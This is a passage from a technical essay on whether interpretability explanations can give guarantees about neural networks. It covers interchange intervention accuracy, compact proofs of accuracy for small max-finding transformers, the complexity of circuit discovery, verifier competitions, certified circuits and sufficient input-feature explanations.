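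Their logic task shows how an explanation can be right for only some inputs. GPT-2 Small had to compute "(*a* and *b*) or *c*". Swapping the supposed final answer at one place in the network gave an IIA of about 0.78. Among the inputs that the explanation fit well, "*a* and *b*" was mostly false, which makes the final answer the same as *c*. The network held only *c* at that place and had not yet computed the final answer. This finding led the researchers to a better explanation.

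They then tested Google's language model Gemma-2-2B on texts with ten statements about people, such as one about John filling a cup with beer. The explanation was that the model finds the person in question by the position of the statement. Only 24% of pairs passed. The explanation worked mainly when the statement was one of the first three or the last. A classifier based on this position rule selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, while one that used features of the model's activations reached 98%. The position rule has the advantage that it doesn't require looking inside the model.

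A high IIA within a group can also be nearly uninformative. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the language spoken in a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% within groups dominated by a single language, such as English. Most swaps in such a group replace "English" with "English", which should change nothing, so an inert part of the network would also pass most of these tests.

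These groups also differ from deployment inputs because Li and colleagues discarded inputs that the model answered wrongly, which a user who does not know the right answer cannot do. This matters little on the task with ten statements, because the model was right more than 98% of the time. A lender could remove the difference by first fixing a membership rule, then drawing new inputs that satisfy it, including those the model answers wrongly, and certifying the IIA on swaps between them.

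### When testing is enough

A sceptic may ask why anyone needs proof when testing already supports life-and-death decisions. *Sequential Analysis* gives the example of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine trial, whose designers planned five analyses and controlled the overall risk of error. Such a trial measures a vaccine's average protection and doesn't require proof of how it works in each person. On this view, careful tests of an AI model should also be enough.

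The sceptic is right about several kinds of claim. If a lender wants to know the share of wrong decisions among applications like those now arriving, 18,400 independent runs with known correct answers will give it to within one percentage point, without any explanation. Tests can also settle a claim about every input when there are few enough inputs to try them all, and one failure refutes such a claim however many inputs there are. Sampled interventions can support claims about a network's inner steps, provided the claims concern averages and somebody has justified the alignment map. Premise 4 is too strong for these cases, because a statistical certificate establishes as much of a match as the question needs.

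Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study auditors who search for failures by choosing each new case in light of earlier results. The auditors look for any group that makes up at least a stated share of the population and on which the model's average score falls below a threshold. They bet against the model on the groups they suspect. Their bets remain valid however they choose the next case, so they sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations.

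Finding a bad group in such an audit proves that the model is not robust, but passing shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find one. Zhou and colleagues proved that passing certifies the model for all sufficiently large groups if the budget grows without limit and the strategy is sure to find a bad group eventually whenever one exists. Even then, the result covers only each group's average and excludes groups below the stated size.

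Testing is not enough when a claim covers every member of a very large set, when the harm is too rare to appear in a sample, when an opponent chooses the inputs, or when conditions change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), for example, simplified versions of small language models matched the originals on familiar kinds of input but less closely on new kinds. A proven average would not have helped, because it too holds only for its stated distribution. A worst-case guarantee would still hold, but only if the set it covers already included the new inputs.

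## Using an explanation to prove a model's accuracy, and what the proof costs

Trying every input proves how accurate a network is without any explanation of how it works, but most networks have far too many possible inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing how a network works makes a shorter proof possible. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The task has 64<sup>4</sup> = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all, so the researchers could compare the result of each shorter proof with the network's exact accuracy. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

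### How the network finds the largest number

Each network has one layer with a single attention head. The head gives each of the four input numbers an attention score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the numbers' contributions. The result is an output score for each of the 64 possible answers, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

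Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism by studying the weights of one network, then confirmed it in the others. Each network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The attention score depends almost entirely on the size of the number and rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by one. Attention weights grow exponentially with scores, so a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. For the input 10, 12, 9, 11, the 12 gets 71% of the weight, the 11 gets 21%, the 10 gets 6% and the 9 gets 2%. Attending to a number mainly raises that number's output score.

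The copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, both matter very little.

### Turning the mechanism into a proof

The proofs have two parts. One is a theorem, which people prove once for all networks of this design: a certain calculation on a network's weights never gives a figure higher than the network's accuracy. The other is the calculation itself, carried out on one network's weights. It is much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. (A complete proof also has to allow for rounding, because the theorem concerns exact real numbers.)

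The proof takes less calculation than brute force because it splits the network into its paths and uses the explanation to simplify each one. It counts an input as correct only if the network would still get it right when the parts the explanation doesn't cover take their most harmful values. The resulting bound may therefore be lower than the network's true accuracy, but it can't be higher.

The "cubic" proof uses only a small part of the explanation. In the input 50, 20, 10, 30, the largest number is 50 and the last is 30, and the network gives its answer at the last position. The head's output is a weighted average, and roughly speaking, an average cannot be worse than the worst thing in it. So if the network is right on every arrangement of 50s, 20s and a final 30, and on every arrangement of 50s, 10s and a final 30, it is also right on the mixed input. This leaves at most 64<sup>3</sup>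 = 262,144 combinations of three numbers to check, and Gross and colleagues assume the worst order for each.

The "sub-cubic" proofs consider only two numbers at a time. The explanation implies that numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the proofs treat them all as one group and assume that the most harmful member is present. They also bound the direct path and the copying separately, as though the worst case of each could occur at the same time.

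Separate bounds can be very loose when two parts depend on the same number. Suppose that the network's margin, meaning the right answer's output score minus its closest rival's, is *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*), where each letter can take two values:

| *y* | *f* for the two values of *x* | *g* for the two values of *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 or 12 | −9 or −8 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |

The smallest margin is 1, whichever value *y* takes, so the network is always right. But adding the smallest *f* to the smallest *g* gives 0 − 9 = −9, which combines values from different rows and proves nothing. The "mean+diff" trick moves the average of *f* over *x* into the other term:

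min(*f* + *g*) ≥ min(mean of *f* over *x* + *g*) + min(*f* − mean of *f* over *x*).

The averages of *f* are 11 and 0.5. Adding the smallest *g* in each row gives 2 and 1.5, so the first term is 1.5. *f* falls at most 1 below its average, so the bound is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. This is lower than the true margin, but it only needs to be positive. With 64 values per letter, this method requires checking about 8,000 pairs instead of 262,144 triples. It works well only when *x* matters much less than *y*, and researchers learn which variables matter less by studying the mechanism.

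Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. The table shows six of them, with the bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2<sup>47</sup> (141 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic, with mean+diff | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 2<sup>21</sup> | 0.349 |
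| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention scores | 2<sup>21</sup> | 0.316 |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of the direct path | 2<sup>21</sup> | 0.0000034 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Going from cubic to sub-cubic reduces the operations by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points. The proof in the last row certifies about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

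A bound of 0.702 means that the proof covers about 70% of inputs. The network also gets nearly all of the others right, but the proof doesn't establish this. The calculation identifies the inputs it covers by their largest number, their last number and the gaps between them, so it gives a worst-case guarantee for a set that a user can recognise in advance. The groups of inputs in the 2021 study of language inference did not provide such a guarantee.

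The savings grow with the length of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2<sup>148</sup> operations, or 2<sup>70</sup> times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof certified an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

### Why small errors can make a bound worthless

A proof that relies on an approximation must allow for every way in which the network departs from it, which loosens the bound. The full table of attention scores has 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number that might receive attention. Some of the proofs that need less computation replace this table with a single pattern in which only the size of the attended number matters. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one. The ratio varies between networks, and proofs of equal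 length generally gave tighter bounds for networks with a higher ratio. In one family of proofs, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. Gross and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

The comparison is valid only between proofs of the same kind. Across all 102 strategies, proofs that used more of the explanation had worse bounds, because researchers had used the explanation to shorten the proofs.

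Even a very accurate approximation can fail if the low-compute method of bounding its error is too pessimistic. The matrix of attention scores is the product of four weight matrices. In one network, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each weight matrix and asked how much the remainder could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores. Each step from one number to the next changes the score by about 7, so the last column converts each answer into steps.

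| Method | Largest difference | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the four remainders and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Bound the differences within rows, without multiplying everything out | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply together the most that each remainder can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences within rows, one array at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the remainders | 2,732 | 390 |

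The true effect is about a quarter of a step, too small to make the head attend more to a smaller number than to a larger one. The crudest bound allows an effect of up to 390 steps, although the largest and smallest possible numbers are only 63 apart, so it cannot rule out any mistake. Each array has some direction in which its error is largest, and the bound assumes that these directions line up perfectly. They don't, but the researchers know of no short way to prove it. They can only multiply the arrays out, which is the computation they wanted to avoid.

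Depth makes matters worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the standard calculation for a network with many layers. If *ε*<sub>*l*</sub> is the bound on the error after layer *l*, and the layer can enlarge an incoming difference by at most a factor *K*, then

*ε*<sub>*l*</sub> ≤ *K* *ε*<sub>*l*−1</sub> + the new error that layer *l* introduces.

If *K* = 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, about 10 after ten layers and more than 10 million after thirty. The actual error might stay near 0.01 throughout. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem.

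### From one attention head to other networks

Later studies applied the method to networks with units that replace negative sums with zero. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used it to settle a dispute. Two earlier studies had examined the same kind of network, which receives two ways of shuffling five objects and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The studies had reached different explanations. Wu and colleagues proposed a third, which accounts for the observations behind both, and tested it as follows:

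1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer. The explanation implies that this margin is the same for every pair of shuffles, so one run is enough.
3. For each pair, bound how far the real network's output scores can differ from the idealised network's.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

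The researchers trained 100 networks. Using the new explanation, they certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. This took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and the advantage grows with the number of possible shuffles. For about half of the networks, they could certify nothing. They inspected these and found that many did not follow the explanation. Excluding all the networks that departed from it raised the average bound from 50.4% to 91.7%. With one of the earlier explanations, which relies on units responding identically to certain families of shuffles, the certified accuracy was 0% for every network.

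This test was stricter than an experiment with interventions. The study that proposed the failed explanation had reported interventions that seemed to support it. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation cannot be true, and the results still seemed to support it. However, a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a calculation takes judgement, and the researchers may have made worst-case assumptions more often than necessary.

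In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the middle layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its 512 units turn the inputs into the outputs. Yip and colleagues found that each unit in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a wave-shaped curve, so that together the units approximate the whole area. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits each rectangle's error, whatever the input. Adding up these limits bounds the layer's error without running the network.

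For the four waves in their main network, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the size of the quantity that the layer approximates, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%. Any bound under 100% is informative, but this one is more than ten times the actual error. The errors from rectangles that are too crowded partly cancel the errors from those that are too sparse, but the researchers could not find a computationally efficient way to prove by how much.

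In all these cases, people wrote the proof by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to avoid this with a crosscoder, which learns a single list of features from which it can reconstruct a network's activations at many layers. A method for turning crosscoders into proofs could apply to any network that has a crosscoder. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple children's stories. They obtained a meaningful bound within a single layer, but the bound for the whole model was useless.

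One source of error is that several features act on the same unit at once. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total. Training the crosscoder to concentrate its features raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. With stronger concentration, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Computing the bound takes less compute when features are concentrated, but concentrating them even further made the reconstruction much worse.

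Software can also automate part of the work by searching for the bound. An algorithm in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares one layer of a network with a proposed replacement. It guesses a bound on the difference between them over a box of possible inputs, then runs a verifier, a program that tries to prove the bound holds. It halves the bound after a success and doubles it after a failure or a timeout. Once it has one bound that passed and one that did not, it narrows the gap between them. This gives a proven error bound for each layer and sample, which must still be propagated through the layers that follow.

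AI systems could take over more of this work without having to be trusted. Wu and colleagues require their calculation to give a valid bound whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation can only make the bound looser. Automation would reduce the labour of writing proofs, but it would not reduce the error that builds up across layers.

### Estimates in place of proofs

If errors build up in a proof but not in the network, one response is to stop assuming the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggest "typical-case heuristic guarantees" and cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC, which also funded the work on compact proofs. The idea is to treat quantities as independent until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise. For example, suppose 100 errors add up in an output, each typically about 0.01 in size and as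 likely to be positive as negative. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is about 1. If they are independent, most cancel and the total is typically about 0.1.

Mathematicians reason like this when they guess how many prime numbers of a certain kind exist, long before anyone can prove it. The estimate is only a default and would change if someone discovered a new connection between the errors, whereas a new discovery can't invalidate a correct proof.

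This default suits the leftover arrays in the transformer, whose errors look like noise and do not line up. It fails when errors line up for an unnoticed reason, which training can produce. ARC's post on surprise accounting proposes comparing explanations without proof by adding the surprise of an explanation's assumptions to the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour once those assumptions are accepted. An explanation that predicts the behaviour perfectly but relies on many unexplained coincidences would score badly. ARC has a working method for estimating rare events without sampling, but developed it for networks with random weights, where independence is far easier to justify than in trained networks.

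### How hard it is to find a circuit

Every proof so far started from a mechanism that people had already found. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find such mechanisms. They asked how the time needed to answer a question about circuits grows with the network's size, in networks made of layers of simple units. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size.

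| Task | Result | A fast algorithm is impossible if |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on one input | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Find a circuit of limited size that does so on every possible input | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Do either in a network with few layers, inputs and outputs, when the circuit is also small | W[1]-hard | FPT ≠ W[1] |
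| Find a circuit that works on one input, and one unit in it whose removal breaks it | Fast algorithm exists | – |

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. FPT ≠ W[1] is a similar conjecture about problems in which some feature, such as the number of layers, stays small. For the tasks in the third row, "fast" means that the running time may rise steeply with the small features but not with the size of the rest of the network.

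FPT ≠ W[1] is the stronger assumption, because it implies P ≠ NP but nobody has shown the reverse. The results in the third row are therefore less secure than those in the first two. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that the one-input task translates efficiently into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs can often solve in practice. Those programs might help find circuits if the translated problems are not too large.

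The difference between the first two rows matters most for guarantees. A proposed circuit is easy to check on one input, but checking it on every input can itself be intractable. The harder task therefore can't be translated in the same way unless another widely held conjecture is false. The task in the last row is easy because one can remove units one at a time until the output changes, then report the unit whose removal changed it. The remaining circuit may still contain many units that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular search methods mostly solve this easier task, which would explain why the circuits these methods find are often too large or fail on other inputs.

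All these results concern the hardest networks of a given size. Trained networks might be easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they are not. Gross and colleagues still found the mechanism in their networks, despite the general hardness. How much computation a proof takes once the mechanism is known is a separate question.

### Whether the explanation is needed

Premise 2 of the Stanford argument is that people need answers in human concepts. Compact proofs give a reason to doubt it, because they establish facts about outputs, such as that the network gives the largest number on at least 95.31% of inputs. Someone who trusts the proof can use this fact without knowing about attention. Checking every input by brute force establishes a stronger fact without an explanation, and verifiers can prove some properties directly from a network's weights.

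The proofs also contain fewer human concepts than one might expect. Gross and colleagues remark that, except in the proofs that required the least compute, most of the insight they used was of the form "the model varies more along this axis than this other axis". The cubic proof has by far the best balance of compute and tightness, and it uses little of the explanation. A program that searched for short proofs might find many such numerical regularities without producing a sentence that a lender or a judge could use.

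A sceptic can add that sampling is even simpler. For the largest-of-four task, testing 18,400 random inputs, about 0.1% of the total, would estimate the accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The same number would be enough for the largest of 20. For someone who only wants the average accuracy on inputs they can sample, a compact proof offers certainty instead of high confidence, but usually gives a looser bound.

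No one can run the brute-force proof for 20 numbers, and the alternative required some knowledge of how the network works. In the shuffling task, a partly correct explanation gave no guarantee, while a more complete one gave a nearly exact guarantee for almost half of the networks. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four approaches to interpretability by standards from the philosophy of science. They regard compact proofs as promising because these proofs take into account many of the qualities that make an explanation good. Judging explanations by whether they lead to short, tight proofs favors those that are both simple and accurate, whereas IIA does not penalize complexity.

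The statement to be proved is also hard to write without human concepts. "The largest number" has an exact definition that everybody accepts, so the theorem means what its readers think it means. "An acceptable decision" and "harm" have no such definition in terms of a network's inputs and outputs, and a proof that used a poor substitute would be valid but irrelevant. A theorem about outputs also doesn't establish how the network computes them. Wu and colleagues' proof shows that the real network and the idealised one give the same answer on the certified pairs, which is behavioural fidelity with a worst-case guarantee. It does not show that their inner steps match, as causal abstraction would.

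Premise 2 therefore doesn't hold for every guarantee. People need to understand the concepts in the question and the answer, but the proof connecting the two doesn't have to use concepts they understand. An explanation is necessary only when the question is about the network's reasoning, such as whether a lending model uses an applicant's ethnicity. For questions about outputs, an explanation can make a proof feasible to compute, but so far it has done so only for small networks on tasks with exact definitions.

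## Robustness to kinds of input

A model is robust to a change in its input if its answer is still acceptable after the change. Robustness concerns the model's outputs, so a proof about it can leave out the model's inner steps. But the proof needs an exact description of the inputs it covers, which is easy to give for some changes and very hard for others.

Small numerical changes are the easy case. To a network, a photograph is a list of numbers *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, … for the brightness of its pixels. Let *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) be the network's score for answer *j*, and let *k* be the answer with the highest score. The network is robust around *x* if

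*f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*z*) > *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*z*) for every other answer *j* and every *z* with |*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ *ε* for all *i*.

Every symbol here has an exact meaning, so a computer can try to prove the statement.

People more often ask about named kinds of input, such as photographs taken in fog, sentences with a negation or applications written in a dialect. The same statement would work if somebody could replace the inequalities with a definition of the kind. But fog changes almost every pixel by a large amount, and a box of numbers wide enough to contain a photograph's foggy version would also contain pictures of other things. In language, adding the single word "not" can reverse the right answer, while a paraphrase can change every word without changing the right answer. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026),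 researchers have not yet developed mathematical models that adequately describe the space of words and the changes that preserve or alter meaning.

Artificial languages are an exception. In the 2021 study of language inference, a program generated every sentence from fixed patterns, so it could list every sentence with a negation. English has no such list, because people also negate with "hardly", "fails to" and "I doubt that".

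### What a faithful explanation has to supply

Suppose that a circuit gives scores *c*<sub>*j*</sub>(*z*) for the same answers as the network, and that somebody has proved two things about a region of inputs. The circuit's and the network's scores never differ by more than *δ*, for any answer. And the circuit's winning margin, *c*<sub>*k*</sub>(*z*) − *c*<sub>*j*</sub>(*z*), is always greater than 2*δ*. Then the network gives answer *k* throughout the region, because

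*f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*z*) − *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*z*) ≥ (*c*<sub>*k*</sub>(*z*) − *δ*) − (*c*<sub>*j*</sub>(*z*) + *δ*) > 0.

The 2 is there because the winner's score may be *δ* lower in the network while a rival's is *δ* higher. The table shows two cases for a lending model with *δ* = 1.

| Circuit's scores | Margin | Worst case for the network | Can the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 7, refuse 4 | 3 | Accept 6, refuse 5 | No |
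| Accept 6, refuse 4.5 | 1.5 | Accept 5, refuse 5.5 | Yes |

An average gap cannot replace *δ*. If the scores agree exactly on 99% of inputs and differ by 10 on the rest, the average gap is only 0.1. A margin of 3 is much larger than that, yet the network may give the opposite answer on the 1% of inputs where they differ. Checking sample points doesn't establish *δ* either, because a random sample can miss a rare fault, as it could in the adding network.

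IIA usually measures only whether the explanation and the network give the same answers on a sample, so it provides neither *δ* nor the margin. A proof that they give the same answer everywhere in the region would make *δ* and the margin unnecessary.

### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

A verifier works out how high and how low each unit's activation can go over the region, layer by layer. For example, suppose the input *x* is 1 and may change by up to 1 in either direction. The network has two units,

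*u* = max(0, *x*) and *v* = max(0, *x* − 1),

and its winning margin is *u* − *v* + 0.5.

| Range of *x* | Range of *u* | Range of *v* | Lowest margin the ranges allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

Over the whole range, the calculation allows a negative margin because it combines *u* = 0 with *v* = 1, which no input produces. The verifier therefore splits the range at 1, where *v* switches on. The margin is positive in both halves, so the network is robust. This is called branch and bound. The best verifiers also track how each activation depends on the input. For example, when *x* is between 1 and 2, *u* − *v* is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1, so the margin is exactly 1.5. Splitting can take a lot of computation because the number of cases can double with every unit that might be on or off.

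*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182, and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck, built in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, came second, deciding 3,108 with no wrong answers. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

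| Network | Weights | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

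A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems change a single pixel. The transformers have only two or three layers, and each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range, yet more than a third of these problems remained undecided. One rival tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This is weak evidence, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this problem set, had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples. Those problems might have exposed a faulty verifier.

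Language models are harder to certify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a calculation that checks whether the next word predicted by GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, stays the same under small changes to the numbers that encode the text. For changes of size 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples. The calculation includes a safety factor of 2, chosen because it removed every false certificate in 450 test cases, so the result is closer to a well-tested estimate than to a proof. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* still predicts that it will become feasible to verify individual properties of models with billions of weights.

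### Circuits that match over a whole region

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use α,β-CROWN to find circuits that provably stay close to the full network. A verifier normally examines one network, so they join the network and a copy of it, reduced to the circuit, into a single doubled network. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. The search then works as follows:

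1. Choose three test images of the same class and a small region around each.
2. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
3. Remove one component, such as a neuron or an image filter, by setting its activation to zero in the copy.
4. Ask the verifier whether the two outputs still differ by at most *δ* everywhere in the three regions. If it can prove this within 45 seconds, leave the component out; otherwise, put it back.
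5. Repeat for every component.

For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the difference only on the three images themselves. They then used the verifier to test whether the resulting circuits held over the regions.

| Task | Components | Allowed change *ε* | Allowed gap *δ* | Circuit size, sampled | Sampled circuits that held | Circuit size, certified | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, certified |
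|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST digits | 34 | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

All the certified circuits were robust, necessarily, because the search removed only components that the verifier had approved for removal. They needed at most about three more components on average, but finding one CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, since a search that also tested altered images, especially ones chosen to make the circuits fail, would probably have found more robust circuits, though it still wouldn't have proved anything about the rest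 of the region.

Widening the region makes the circuits less useful as explanations because they include more of the network. On MNIST, certified circuits averaged 14.5 of the network's 34 neurons when each pixel could change by 0.005, and 28.8 when it could change by 0.05. At 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held throughout the region. An explanation that covers a broad region may therefore have to be nearly as complicated as the network.

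Setting a circuit's omitted components to zero is an arbitrary choice, and the circuit may match the network only under that choice. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a patching guarantee, which requires the circuit's output to stay within *δ* of the network's when the circuit's input is fixed and the omitted components take any activations that the network produces for inputs in a region. Among circuits found by setting the omitted components to zero, between 38.0% and 58.0% met this requirement, depending on the task. Among those found using average activations instead, the range was 33.3% to 63.3%. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages. On CIFAR-10, with a much tighter *δ* of 0.1, the certified circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters.

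In the image classification tasks, the main certificate covers only the score for the correct answer, but the margin argument needs a limit on every score. If *δ* is 2 and the circuit scores an image 10 for "3" and 4 for "8", the network's score for "3" is at least 8, but its score for "8" could be anything. The researchers tried a version on MNIST that keeps all ten of the network's scores within 4 of the circuit's. Certified circuits then needed 28.1 of the 34 neurons on average, and only 6% of the sampled circuits met the limit. Even with this certificate, someone would still have to prove that the circuit's margin is always greater than 8 before concluding that the network is robust. TaxiNet avoids this problem because it has a single numerical output, so its certificate directly shows that the network stays within 0.92 of the circuit, which is about the network's typical error.

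### When a circuit is as small as possible

A circuit can pass every test and still contain parts that do nothing useful. Hadad and colleagues use a network of six components to distinguish four standards of minimality. The network returns "true" when an odd number of its components are true. Component 1 copies the second input, components 2 and 3 copy the first, components 4 and 5 each compute "exclusive or", and component 6 is always false. The duplicates cancel, so the network returns the second input.

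| Standard | Requirement | Circuit that meets it but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Some component is essential | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks the match | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit matches | 1 (the strictest standard) |

In the circuit {1, 2, 3}, components 2 and 3 are copies of the first input. If only one of them is removed, the circuit no longer matches the model, but removing both leaves component 1, which matches on its own. The circuits {2, 4} and {1} share no components, so even a circuit from which nothing can be removed may not be the only way to get the answer.

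The one-pass search above is certain to find a subset-minimal circuit only if adding components never breaks a match. Hadad and colleagues proved that this condition holds when a circuit has to satisfy the input and patching guarantees together, provided that the patching region contains the input region and allows any mixture of activations from its different inputs. To check whether a smaller circuit could exist, they looked for small groups of components whose removal breaks the full network's match. Every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each group, which sets a minimum size. Some of the MNIST circuits were already at that minimum, so no smaller circuit satisfies the same guarantees.

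None of this is needed to find out whether a network is robust to small numerical changes. The doubled network contains the original, so a verifier that can handle both halves can usually check the original directly, with less work. The circuit does identify which components suffice, but a list of filter numbers is not yet an explanation in human concepts.

### Explanations made of input features

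An explanation can also name parts of the input instead of parts of the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of input features that are enough to fix the network's answer. If these features keep their present values, the answer cannot change, even if every other feature varies by up to *ε*. For a loan, the set might be income and existing debt. The applicant would then know that no change of up to *ε* in the other fields could affect the decision.

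The worked example has three features, set to 0, 1 and 1. The network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it predicts class 2. To test whether the last two features are sufficient for that prediction, the verifier fixes them at 1 and lets the first vary from 0 to 1. One inner unit computes twice the first feature plus twice the second plus the third, so it ranges from 3 to 5. Carrying the ranges through to the output gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so the last two features are sufficient.

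To find a small set of sufficient features, the algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, which takes one verification per feature. Bassan and colleagues speed this up by merging units that behave alike to form a much smaller network. This network returns ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's scores. If the lowest score for the winning class is at least as high as the highest score for any other class, the features are sufficient for the original network too. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive, and the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again.

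The merged network resembles what the Stanford argument requires, because it is simpler than the original and conclusions about it provably also hold for the original. Its ranges serve the same purpose as *δ*, and they can be narrow for some inputs and wide for others. But its units have no more human meaning than the original's, and the human concepts come only from the input features. An applicant can use the concept of "income", but a set of pixels may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

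### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Each of these certificates covers a small region around known inputs. A new kind of input usually lies far outside that region, where an explanation can fail in either direction. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the closing brackets in sequences such as "([])[]", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The networks were almost perfect on sequences with new structures and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

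The researchers then simplified the part of the network that finds the matching opening bracket. They compared each simplified network with the original:

| Simplification | Familiar structures | New structures | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the four strongest directions in the activations | Almost always the same prediction | Predictions often differ, and the original is better | Predictions often differ |
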